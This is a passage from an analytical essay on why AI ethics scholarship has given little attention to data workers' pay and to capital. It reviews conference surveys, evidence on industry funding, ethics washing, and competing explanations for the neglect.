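Nearly a fifth of the social science papers is not a tiny share, but the topics Cole and colleagues list are mostly well-being, recruitment, management and biased decisions, and none of their examples is about the people who label data. The search could also miss research on data workers that doesn't use the phrase "AI ethics". It is therefore reasonable evidence that people who write under that label neglected data work, but weaker evidence that scholars in general did.

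### Conference papers from 2018 to 2021

Two reviews cover the field's main conferences in the years around Estrada's paper. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) sorted 224 FAccT papers by topic. Fairness came up in 69 per cent of them, transparency and accountability in 26 per cent each, and long-term impact in 17 per cent, while 31 per cent covered other topics, such as privacy. Labour was not one of the main categories, so a paper about annotators would have been counted under a broader one. This suggests that labour was not prominent, but it doesn't show how many such papers there were.

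For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) collected 535 papers from FAccT and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They analysed 526, reading the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each. They judged 52 per cent to be concrete, meaning that the papers discussed real systems or particular groups of people. Forty per cent did not mention any effect of algorithms on individuals or groups, though that share fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2021. Papers that named a group harmed by algorithms most often named one defined by race or gender.

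Birhane and colleagues did not record whether papers dealt with labour or capital, so their survey does not prove that the field ignored labour, as critics sometimes claim. Studies of moderators' injuries and of errors in face recognition would both have counted as concrete. The findings fit Estrada's complaint about ideal theory much better, because they show how often authors discussed ethics without referring to anyone in particular, though the field was improving in this respect.

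Some members of the field had noticed the gap. Laufer and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 918 people connected with FAccT, and 60 replied. When asked which values the conference should address, respondents suggested studying the structural side of justice, including "the role of power and capitalism". The response rate was under 7 per cent, so it is unclear how many of their colleagues agreed.

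### Counting the newer papers

FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full submissions this year, up from 812 the year before, so these surveys of papers from 2018 to 2021 are a poor guide to its present balance of topics. Its call for papers invites work on the economic effects of computer systems, and the UT Austin School of Information (2026) reports that this year's programme included tutorial and workshop sessions on power in AI supply chains. However, nobody seems to have published a count of papers on labour or capital at FAccT or AIES for 2025 or 2026.

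A language model could now make such a count cheaply. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) spent €8,300 using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 26 kinds of information from 1,603 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They checked the model against a test set that people had labelled and then discussed until they agreed. It matched the final labels about 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as two people had matched each other before the discussion. Agreement was highest for plainly stated facts, such as pay, and lower where coders had to interpret the text. A count of papers that mention wages would therefore be more reliable than a count of papers that analyse capital.

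The study itself shows how much attention these researchers give to the people who label their data. It covers 2,667 annotation tasks.

| What the authors report about pay | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Annotators worked unpaid | 9.0% | 15.3% |
| Annotators were paid, with no amount given | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Annotators were paid, with a figure | 18.1% | 31.8% |

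Authors have become much more open about whether they paid annotators, but about a third of those who did pay still give no amount, much the same as before. The unpaid annotators include authors who labelled their own data. The figures may also overstate how openly the field reports pay, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers by searching for words related to annotation, and authors who put such words in a title or abstract probably describe the annotation work more fully than others.

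Most of these authors are engineers and linguists, so the study does not measure AI ethics. It shows that the people who commission data work have started to disclose more about it, but they can disclose a wage without asking whether it is fair.

### The growth of research on data work

Estrada's complaint was already incomplete in 2020. In 2019, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri of Microsoft Research had published *Ghost Work*, about people in the United States and India who do small online tasks that software can't. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) connected annotation with mining and warehouse work, and argued that AI is an extractive industry. Miceli and Posada later published research on annotators in Venezuela and Argentina, and in 2024 Smart and colleagues presented a Marxist account of annotation at FAccT.

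In 2022, Callum Cant, Mark Graham and two co-authors reported only 58 papers. Two years later, Cant, Graham and James Muldoon published *Feeding the Machine*, a book with the same title as Dzieza and Field's article about human data. Each chapter follows one person involved in producing AI, including an annotator, an engineer and an investor. The chapter on the investor is relevant here because most studies of data work go no further than the outsourcing firm or the lead firm, leaving out their investors.

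Including neighbouring fields makes the literature look large. Qin and Cheon's searches of human-computer interaction found 313 relevant papers up to November 2025. The review *Digital Labor* (2025) began with over 300 papers from 2015 to 2024 and analysed 143 of them. Neither review gives the total number of papers published in its field, so these figures can't be converted into shares. Scandinavian researchers were already designing workplace software with trade unions in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to Qin and Cheon this attention to labour later faded.

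Most of this research appeared outside FAccT and AIES, so it counts against Estrada only if AI ethics is defined broadly. On that definition, Estrada's charge that the field ignored data work was too strong even when it was made. The best reading seems to be that scholars studied data work, but guidelines and fairness papers made little use of their findings.

### Three kinds of AI ethics

The neglect might also belong to only part of the field. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, separates the field by what its members are trying to do:

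- "Ethics and AI" judges the tasks and goals of AI systems by outside moral standards, often a list of principles.
- "Ethics in AI" tries to build moral standards into a system's design, for example by choosing a mathematical measure of fairness.
- "Ethics of AI" studies how AI systems and shared activities such as medicine or teaching change each other.

Ratti argues that critics often fault one kind of AI ethics for not doing what another kind is meant to do. For instance, engineers complain that principles are too vague to program, but principles are meant to guide the discussion in which a community has to work out the detailed rules.

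This is a good defence of some papers. A computer scientist who compares two measures of fairness can reasonably leave wages in Nairobi to someone else. But the defence works only if the subject is someone's job, and none of Ratti's three definitions mentions the people who produce AI. Ratti describes a system's structure as its training data, the learning process, the resulting model and the procedures practitioners follow, which includes the labels but not the people who wrote them. "Ethics of AI" covers the places where people use a system. This suits research on Uber drivers, but annotators mostly do their work before anyone uses the product.

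"Ethics and AI" could take on data work most easily. Ratti defends its principles by arguing that common morality applies to all human conduct, including developing AI. Buying labelled data is human conduct too, so principles such as justice should apply to the contract as well as to the finished chatbot. But Ratti's definition leaves out data work, because it covers only what systems do and what they are for.

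This suggests that the gap extends across the whole field as Ratti describes it. However, Ratti did not sample the literature systematically, and the scheme may leave out research that others would include. The scheme can include work on corporate power, and Ratti cites a 2022 paper by Rosalie Waelen that treats AI ethics as a critical theory concerned with power and emancipation. Profit comes up mainly as a practical obstacle, because ethicists inside companies have to persuade colleagues to accept limits that may cost money.

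### Studying labour and analysing capital

Qin and Cheon mainly criticise researchers in their own field for usually describing workers' experiences and proposing a better design without explaining what produces the conditions. One of their examples is wage theft, for which researchers have built tools that help workers record unpaid hours and may help them claim the money. Qin and Cheon would also ask how employers make the theft possible by splitting jobs into small tasks and changing which minutes count as working time. Researchers studying an Outlier contractor could describe the problem by measuring the unpaid minutes after the timer runs out. To analyse the role of capital, they would ask why the company pays by the task, who keeps the savings and whether competition would let it do otherwise.

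Qin and Cheon judge the research by a Marxist standard, which is too narrow for measuring the neglect of capital and labour in general. Dube and colleagues' experiments on Mechanical Turk also help to explain why pay is low, but they attribute it to buyers' power over wages and do not mention surplus value. Jackson and Kanik use a model to show who gains from a monopoly over AI, but they do not object to private ownership. Economists do analyse capital in AI, but they rarely present the results as AI ethics.

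Within this subject, AI ethics has taken up corporate power most readily. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) urged the conference to go beyond disclosing research funding when dealing with conflicts of interest, and to let activists speak there. They addressed the industry's influence on research, a narrower subject than how private ownership affects the technology.

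Attard-Frost and Widder come closer to capital, at least in scope, in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2024). They reviewed 67 sources and counted labour and finance among the resources that go into AI, alongside data, software and hardware. But they define a value chain as a structure in which many people "co-create" value, and they do not treat value as having a measurable price. On that definition, a moderator in Nairobi and a Meta shareholder both help create value, and it is hard to say whether either gets too little. They chose their sources to show the range of concerns, so the review can't show how common any of them is.

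Mühlhoff makes the most explicit call to study capital in the *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, which closes *The Ethics of AI*. Mühlhoff wants the field to examine "modes of capital accumulation" and "forms of exploitation", and to ask which business models drive each new product. Mühlhoff also dismisses much fairness research as a free bug-fixing service for industry. That is unfair to research such as Obermeyer's study, which led to a less biased version of the hospital program. Mühlhoff is more convincing in arguing that studying only an algorithm's errors will not show why a company built it. The manifesto is a plan for research, and its publication in 2025 suggests that Mühlhoff believed little such research had been done.

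Data work is no longer neglected, although it may still be a small part of what the field's conferences publish. Capital gets less attention, and even among the 313 papers on labour that Qin and Cheon found, few explain how owners profit from the work. Research that puts figures on those profits is rarest, and most of the useful numbers on wages, margins and returns come from economists, journalists, unions and market analysts.

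Research of this kind would not necessarily support the critics, since someone who studies capital closely may conclude that it does more good than harm. AI ethics may have few people inclined to argue this. Of the 54 respondents who described their politics in the survey by Laufer and colleagues, two-thirds called themselves liberal and none chose conservative or libertarian. Among those who wrote in their own answer, "socialist" was the most common.

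## Why AI ethics has been reluctant to analyse capital

Many people in AI ethics are on the left, so a dislike of criticising capitalism is unlikely to be the whole reason why the field has produced so little work on capital. Estrada mentions a cynical explanation, that the ethics programmes at AI conferences exist to make companies look responsible, and admits that it has "the evidence on its side". Estrada then sets it aside in good faith and looks for causes that don't assume bad motives, though this doesn't make the cynical explanation less likely to be true.

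### Ideal theory

The philosopher Charles Mills made the original complaint in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He objected to philosophers who start from a model society, in which institutions work and nearly everyone obeys just rules, and then say little about societies built on domination. He thought such models appeal to privileged people because their lives come closest to them. He did not object to ideals as such, since anyone who calls something unjust is using one.

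Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, found the same habit in research on fair algorithms. Researchers choose an ideal, for instance that race should make no difference to a decision. They turn it into a fairness metric, a formula for how far an algorithm's results differ between groups, and adjust the algorithm until the difference is small.

This procedure can miss an injustice. A judge who refuses parole to everyone passes the test because all groups are treated alike. Measuring a gap also doesn't establish who caused it or who should fix it, and closing the gap can harm some of the people it was meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with admissions data from a computer science graduate programme, in which the algorithm could not use gender directly. It closed the gap between men and women by favouring subfields that women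 tend to choose, which disadvantaged women in the subfields where they were scarcest.

Fairness metrics would also miss low pay. If an outsourcing firm in Nairobi pays every annotator $2 an hour whatever their race or sex, a fairness metric shows no gap. Comparing annotators with the lead firm's shareholders would show an enormous gap, but these metrics compare groups that discrimination law protects, which do not include low-paid workers.

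Estrada suggests that researchers like to discuss ideals because it lets them postpone arguments about specific cases. AI ethics brings together philosophers, lawyers and engineers, nearly all of whom are beginners in some part of the subject. Two scholars from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and start work on implementing it. Agreeing on what fairness requires in a particular hospital or contract is much harder.

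If ideal theory were the main cause, the field should have neglected actual conditions of every kind and given capital more attention as its research became more concrete. The evidence fits only partly. The conference papers that Birhane and colleagues reviewed did become more concrete between 2018 and 2021, and research on data work was growing at about the same time. But authors who named a harmed group most often chose one defined by race or gender. Estrada also says that the field had made some progress on racism and sexism while still struggling with capitalism. Ideal theory can't explain that difference, because a researcher who has stopped idealising is as free to study wages as race.

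Idealised theories can also be very critical of capital. Roemer's test for exploitation uses a highly idealised comparison in which everyone has an equal share of society's property. John Rawls, the usual target of complaints about ideal theory, concluded that even capitalism with a generous welfare state is unjust, because it lets a small group own most of the productive property. The philosopher Leif Hancox-Li adds that a model by itself makes no claims about the actual world, so the fault must lie in how people use it. Ideal theory gives people a convenient way to avoid the subject of capital, but it doesn't explain why they want to avoid it.

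### Money from technology companies

Funding from technology companies could limit the analysis of capital in AI ethics in two ways. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid subjects the company dislikes, or the company may fund people who were never going to raise them. In either case, researchers with ties to technology companies would probably write less about capital than researchers without such ties.

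In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) used published CVs to measure how common ties to 14 large technology companies were among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject since 2015.

| Professors whose funding is known | Direct company funding | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
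|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Those working on AI | 58% (48 of 83) | 88% (75 of 85) |
| Those with an AI ethics paper | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

They also searched *Nature* and *Science* for position papers on AI's effects on society and found 17. Ten of these had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies.

These figures show that ties are common, but they are weaker evidence about ethics research in particular than they seem. Professors with an ethics paper were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI professors, so the companies were probably paying for AI research in general. The funding of another 16 ethics professors was unknown, and if none of them had direct funding, the share with it would be 39 per cent. Counting papers also gives a higher figure than counting people. If one author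 in five had a tie, 59 per cent of four-author papers would have at least one author with a tie.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies to the tobacco industry, which paid for research that drew attention away from smoking. They don't claim that technology companies intend to do the same, because litigation forced tobacco firms to release their internal documents and nothing similar has happened to technology companies. They also didn't check whether authors with ties to these companies reached different conclusions.

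No one seems to have repeated the count for AI ethics. The closest recent study is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties in 49 per cent of the papers, although only 21 per cent of authors had any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that should have been disclosed.

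Their most relevant finding is that ties to companies were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves spread content. This pattern would appear if companies preferred studies of their users to studies of their products, but also if researchers who study users needed the companies' data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that they can't tell whether companies change what researchers study or support those whose interests already suit them. The most common tie was a past collaboration with a company's employee, which need not involve any payment.

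In other fields, a study's conclusions often correlate with who funded it. Lenard Lesser and colleagues (2007) found that studies of soft drinks, juice and milk funded entirely by industry had more than seven times the odds of a favourable conclusion compared with studies that had no industry funding. A similar comparison would be hard to make among the AI ethics professors in the Abdallas' sample, because only one of the 33 had no industry tie.

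Philosophers have been arguing about this since the summer of 2026. Cailin O'Connor, one of the researchers behind the social media study, and Craig Callender wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose their links to industry. Their post about the letter, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), points out that a company can skew a field without corrupting anyone, by supporting only the research that suits it. About 170 people had signed the letter when the post appeared.

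Researchers do not always disclose their company ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 authors of a prominent article on AI policy had company affiliations that the article did not mention. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

Victor Kumar accepts the case for disclosure but doubts that the money matters much. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, published in Open Questions, he argues that the vast majority of philosophical work on AI is already critical, partly because journals prefer articles that find problems with the technology. He adds that other funders, such as the Mellon Foundation, steer research too. In 2020, Mellon decided to put social justice first in all its grants. A grant linked to the John Templeton Foundation supported Kumar's own essay. Callender replied that a funded minority can still do damage. Public and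 charitable money paid for most of the research linking smoking to cancer, yet a small amount of industry research helped to mislead the public for decades.

Kumar's objection works well against the idea that companies have bought the field's approval. It is weaker as a defence of the field's choice of topics, because a philosopher can spend a career criticising biased algorithms without asking who owns the companies behind them. But it is also a difficulty for people who blame industry money, because if the biggest funder of the humanities rewards research on injustice, one would expect it to draw scholars towards exploitation as a topic.

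Another difficulty for the theory is that company employees have done some of the work it predicts they would avoid. Employees of Google, Microsoft and DeepMind wrote or helped to write *Ghost Work*, the Marxist account of annotation at FAccT and the paper that applied the idea of colonialism to AI. Companies may mind general criticism of capitalism less than criticism of a product they are about to sell. In 2020 Google ended the employment of Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google said she had resigned.

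Funding can also influence research indirectly. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) argue in *Economies of Virtue* that government cuts to university funding have left humanities scholars looking for topics that someone will pay for, including AI ethics. They mention that their own book, a collection of critical essays on the field, grew out of an A$9,000 grant. In *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025) found that university researchers absorb the commercial thinking of technology firms and aim for results that apply at scale in many settings. A study of one outsourcing contract in Nairobi would not meet that aim, even if the researcher had never taken company money.

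### Ethics washing and subordinated networks

The cynical explanation is ethics washing, a term modelled on greenwashing for talk about ethics that helps a company look responsible or delay regulation while it carries on as before. Fazelpour and Lipton describe how fairness research can serve this purpose by letting a company keep its system and use a metric to claim a "certificate of fairness". The hiring platform Pymetrics called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on one metric.

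James Steinhoff, who co-wrote *Inhuman Power*, argued in 2023 that this account is true but incomplete, because AI ethics also produces things that companies use. He borrows the idea of a subordinated innovation network from the economist Cecilia Rikap. In such a network, a large firm indirectly plans research done by universities, start-ups and individuals, and takes most of the benefit. Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall found that Google had published papers with 3,397 other organisations by 2019 but shared ownership of only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications.

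Steinhoff's explanation of the silence about capital runs as follows.

1. A company must put profit first or lose to its competitors.
2. Ethics sometimes requires giving up profit, so the conflict between the two has no solution.
3. A researcher who says so makes the project of ethical AI look pointless and is unlikely to get industry funding.
4. Researchers need an income, so most of them accept that ethics must be compatible with profit.
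5. They then produce principles, checklists and adjustments that companies can adopt without changing how they make money.

If AI ethics is only ethics washing, we would expect companies to publicise the research and ignore its results, whereas if Steinhoff is right, we would expect them to use the results in their products. There are examples of both. Microsoft laid off its whole Ethics and Society team in early 2023, while it was rushing to release OpenAI's models to customers. But IBM built fairness metrics into a software toolkit, and Microsoft and IBM improved their facial analysis software after researchers showed that it performed worse on women and people with darker skin.

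One would also expect these improvements if AI ethics were working. For example, the manufacturer of the hospital program that Obermeyer's team studied helped make it less biased. Steinhoff could say, perhaps rightly, that this made the program easier to sell, but it also made sicker patients more likely to get help. A theory is hard to test if it counts every reform a company accepts as a service to capital and every reform it rejects as proof of the conflict. Steinhoff describes the paper as theoretical and in need of empirical work.

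The first step is also too strong. To show that even supporters of capitalism see the conflict, Steinhoff cites Milton Friedman, the best-known defender of the view that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits. But Friedman expected companies to obey the law and respect ethical custom while doing so. Competition also does not force every company to save every dollar, and Alphabet could easily afford to pay data workers more.

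*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes a looser arrangement, in which the conference needs big companies' failings as material and the companies gain legitimacy by taking part. This seems to fit the evidence better than the idea that companies plan the network, since each side could benefit without directing the other. It would also give scholars a mild reason to prefer problems that companies are willing to discuss.

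### American attitudes and the risk of dismissal

Estrada also writes of "deep layers of ideological and cultural resistance" to criticism of capital, especially in the United States, but offers no evidence for it. Polling only partly supports the claim. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 54 per cent of Americans viewed capitalism positively and 39 per cent viewed socialism positively. But among Democrats, 66 per cent viewed socialism positively and 42 per cent capitalism, and American academics are much more likely to be Democrats than Republicans. The resistance may come from the people scholars want to persuade, such as members of Congress, company managers and donors.

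If American culture explains this reluctance, we would expect scholars in other countries to write about capital more often. Much of the work that focuses on capital comes from Canada, Britain, Germany and Australia, but so does a great deal of AI ethics that ignores it. Nobody seems to have compared the share of AI ethics work that focuses on capital in these countries with the share in the United States.

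Fear of losing a job could produce the same silence without any cultural aversion. In 2025 Microsoft dismissed several employees who had protested against its sales to the Israeli military, including two who joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. A month after the sit-in, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, so the protests may have had some effect. In September 2025, *Wired* reported that the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two of them complained to the American labour regulator that their employer had punished them for speaking up.

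Later that year more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed an open letter criticising how fast the company was spending on AI. They wanted ordinary employees to have a say in how Amazon uses AI. In January 2026 several hundred people at Google, Meta, Amazon and other companies signed a letter asking their chief executives to cancel contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency.

Most of these campaigns concern particular customers, jobs or the climate, and none includes a demand to end private ownership. The Amazon letter comes closest to criticising capital because it is about who makes the decisions. Estrada complained in 2020 that AI ethics scholars rarely took up such organising. Fear of dismissal is a good explanation for company researchers' reluctance to analyse capital, but it hardly applies to tenured professors, who are best placed to do so.

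### Reasons for leaving capital aside

Scholars may also have decided that capital is the wrong place to start. One argument is that it is too broad to guide action. Fazelpour and Lipton want researchers to find the mechanism behind an injustice and the people responsible for changing it, but "capitalism" doesn't identify anyone in particular. An engineer trying to fix a biased hiring program can act on the finding that it copies past hiring decisions, but not on the finding that capitalism caused the bias.

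This objection is sound against vague criticism, but analysis of capital can be as specific as anything else in the field. It can examine how much OpenAI paid Sama for an hour of labelling and how much of that reached the labeller, and these figures suggest that OpenAI could have paid more. The objection therefore applies to treating capitalism as a single cause, not to studying contracts, margins and ownership.

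Another argument is that talk of capitalism divides people who could otherwise work together. In 2019, for example, the Republican congressman Jim Jordan joined Democrats in calling for limits on the government's use of facial recognition. He would presumably not have joined a campaign against private ownership. Estrada criticises the way people who agree on an ideal can cooperate without settling what lies behind it, but here that counts as an advantage. Such cooperation seems valuable when campaigners want one definite rule. It is less useful for raising data workers' pay, because people can't postpone the disagreement about who should bear the cost.

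Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, give a careful defence of starting with technology. They accept that computing can't solve injustice by itself, but argue that it can support wider reform, for example by measuring a problem or showing that it has no technical solution. Computing can also act as a synecdoche, drawing attention to a larger problem that it is part of. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) is about poverty, but its account of the algorithms that administer poverty policy attracted many readers who would not have opened a book on the policy itself.

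Such attention can lead to changes beyond the technology. In Los Angeles, a system that ranked homeless people for scarce housing contributed to a 2016 city strategy, and more money for cheap housing followed. The system was not the only cause, but it may have helped to show that ranking people better would not make up for a lack of homes. Critics of facial recognition also asked for more than equal accuracy, and several American cities banned police from using it.

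Abebe and colleagues admit that the strategy is risky, since people may fix the software and lose interest in the wider problem. They discuss prisoners in Finland who labelled text for an AI start-up, which mostly technology journalists covered. The scholar Lilly Irani said that the excitement about AI was only the hook for a very old kind of exploitation. Low-paid work would remain if the start-up closed.

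They also report a sharper objection from the researcher Sebastian Benthall, who calls the focus on engineers and technology companies "a moral smokescreen". Benthall thinks that AI ethics has become an awkward stand-in for the rise of a few giant corporations. Following a remark by Luke Stark, he suggests that people avoid saying the argument is about capitalism because it would seem impolite and make the problem look less urgent. In his view, starting the discussion with technology leaves out the political and economic questions.

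Which of them is right probably depends on the problem. When a hiring program is biased, a focus on technology leads fairly directly to the issue of discrimination in hiring, but it leads less directly to the economics of data work. Public fascination with ChatGPT brought attention to labellers earning less than $2 an hour, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI should have chosen a better supplier. Explaining why suppliers compete on price requires economics.

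### Telling the explanations apart

Ideal theory is the easiest explanation to distinguish from the others, because it can't explain why AI ethics has paid more attention to race and gender than to capital. It may have slowed the study of capital, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the neglect.

Industry money, American culture and fear of dismissal would each explain why AI ethicists are silent about capital in particular, so the silence alone doesn't show which of them is responsible. A researcher could compare scholars with and without industry ties in several countries, and check whether individuals changed topic after receiving a grant or received it because of the topic they already worked on. The existing studies of AI ethics don't allow these comparisons. Nearly all the professors the Abdallas studied had industry ties, and all of them worked at four elite North American universities.

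The principled reasons for not analysing capital are hard to separate from the others, since someone who benefits from avoiding a subject may find the arguments for avoiding it persuasive. But a scholar who sincerely holds those reasons should be willing to discuss capital where it is the most useful part of the explanation. Abebe and colleagues meet that standard by saying openly that exploitative work existed long before computing and that better algorithms won't end it.

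Secrecy may matter as much as any of these causes. Researchers can test many algorithms from outside by changing the inputs and looking at the outputs, but companies usually keep wages, contract prices and margins secret. Outsiders know what OpenAI paid Sama only because someone leaked the documents. Few people in AI ethics are also trained to read company accounts. If secrecy is the main obstacle, research on AI companies' finances should grow now that Anthropic has to publish its accounts. If it doesn't, money, culture and fear become more likely explanations.
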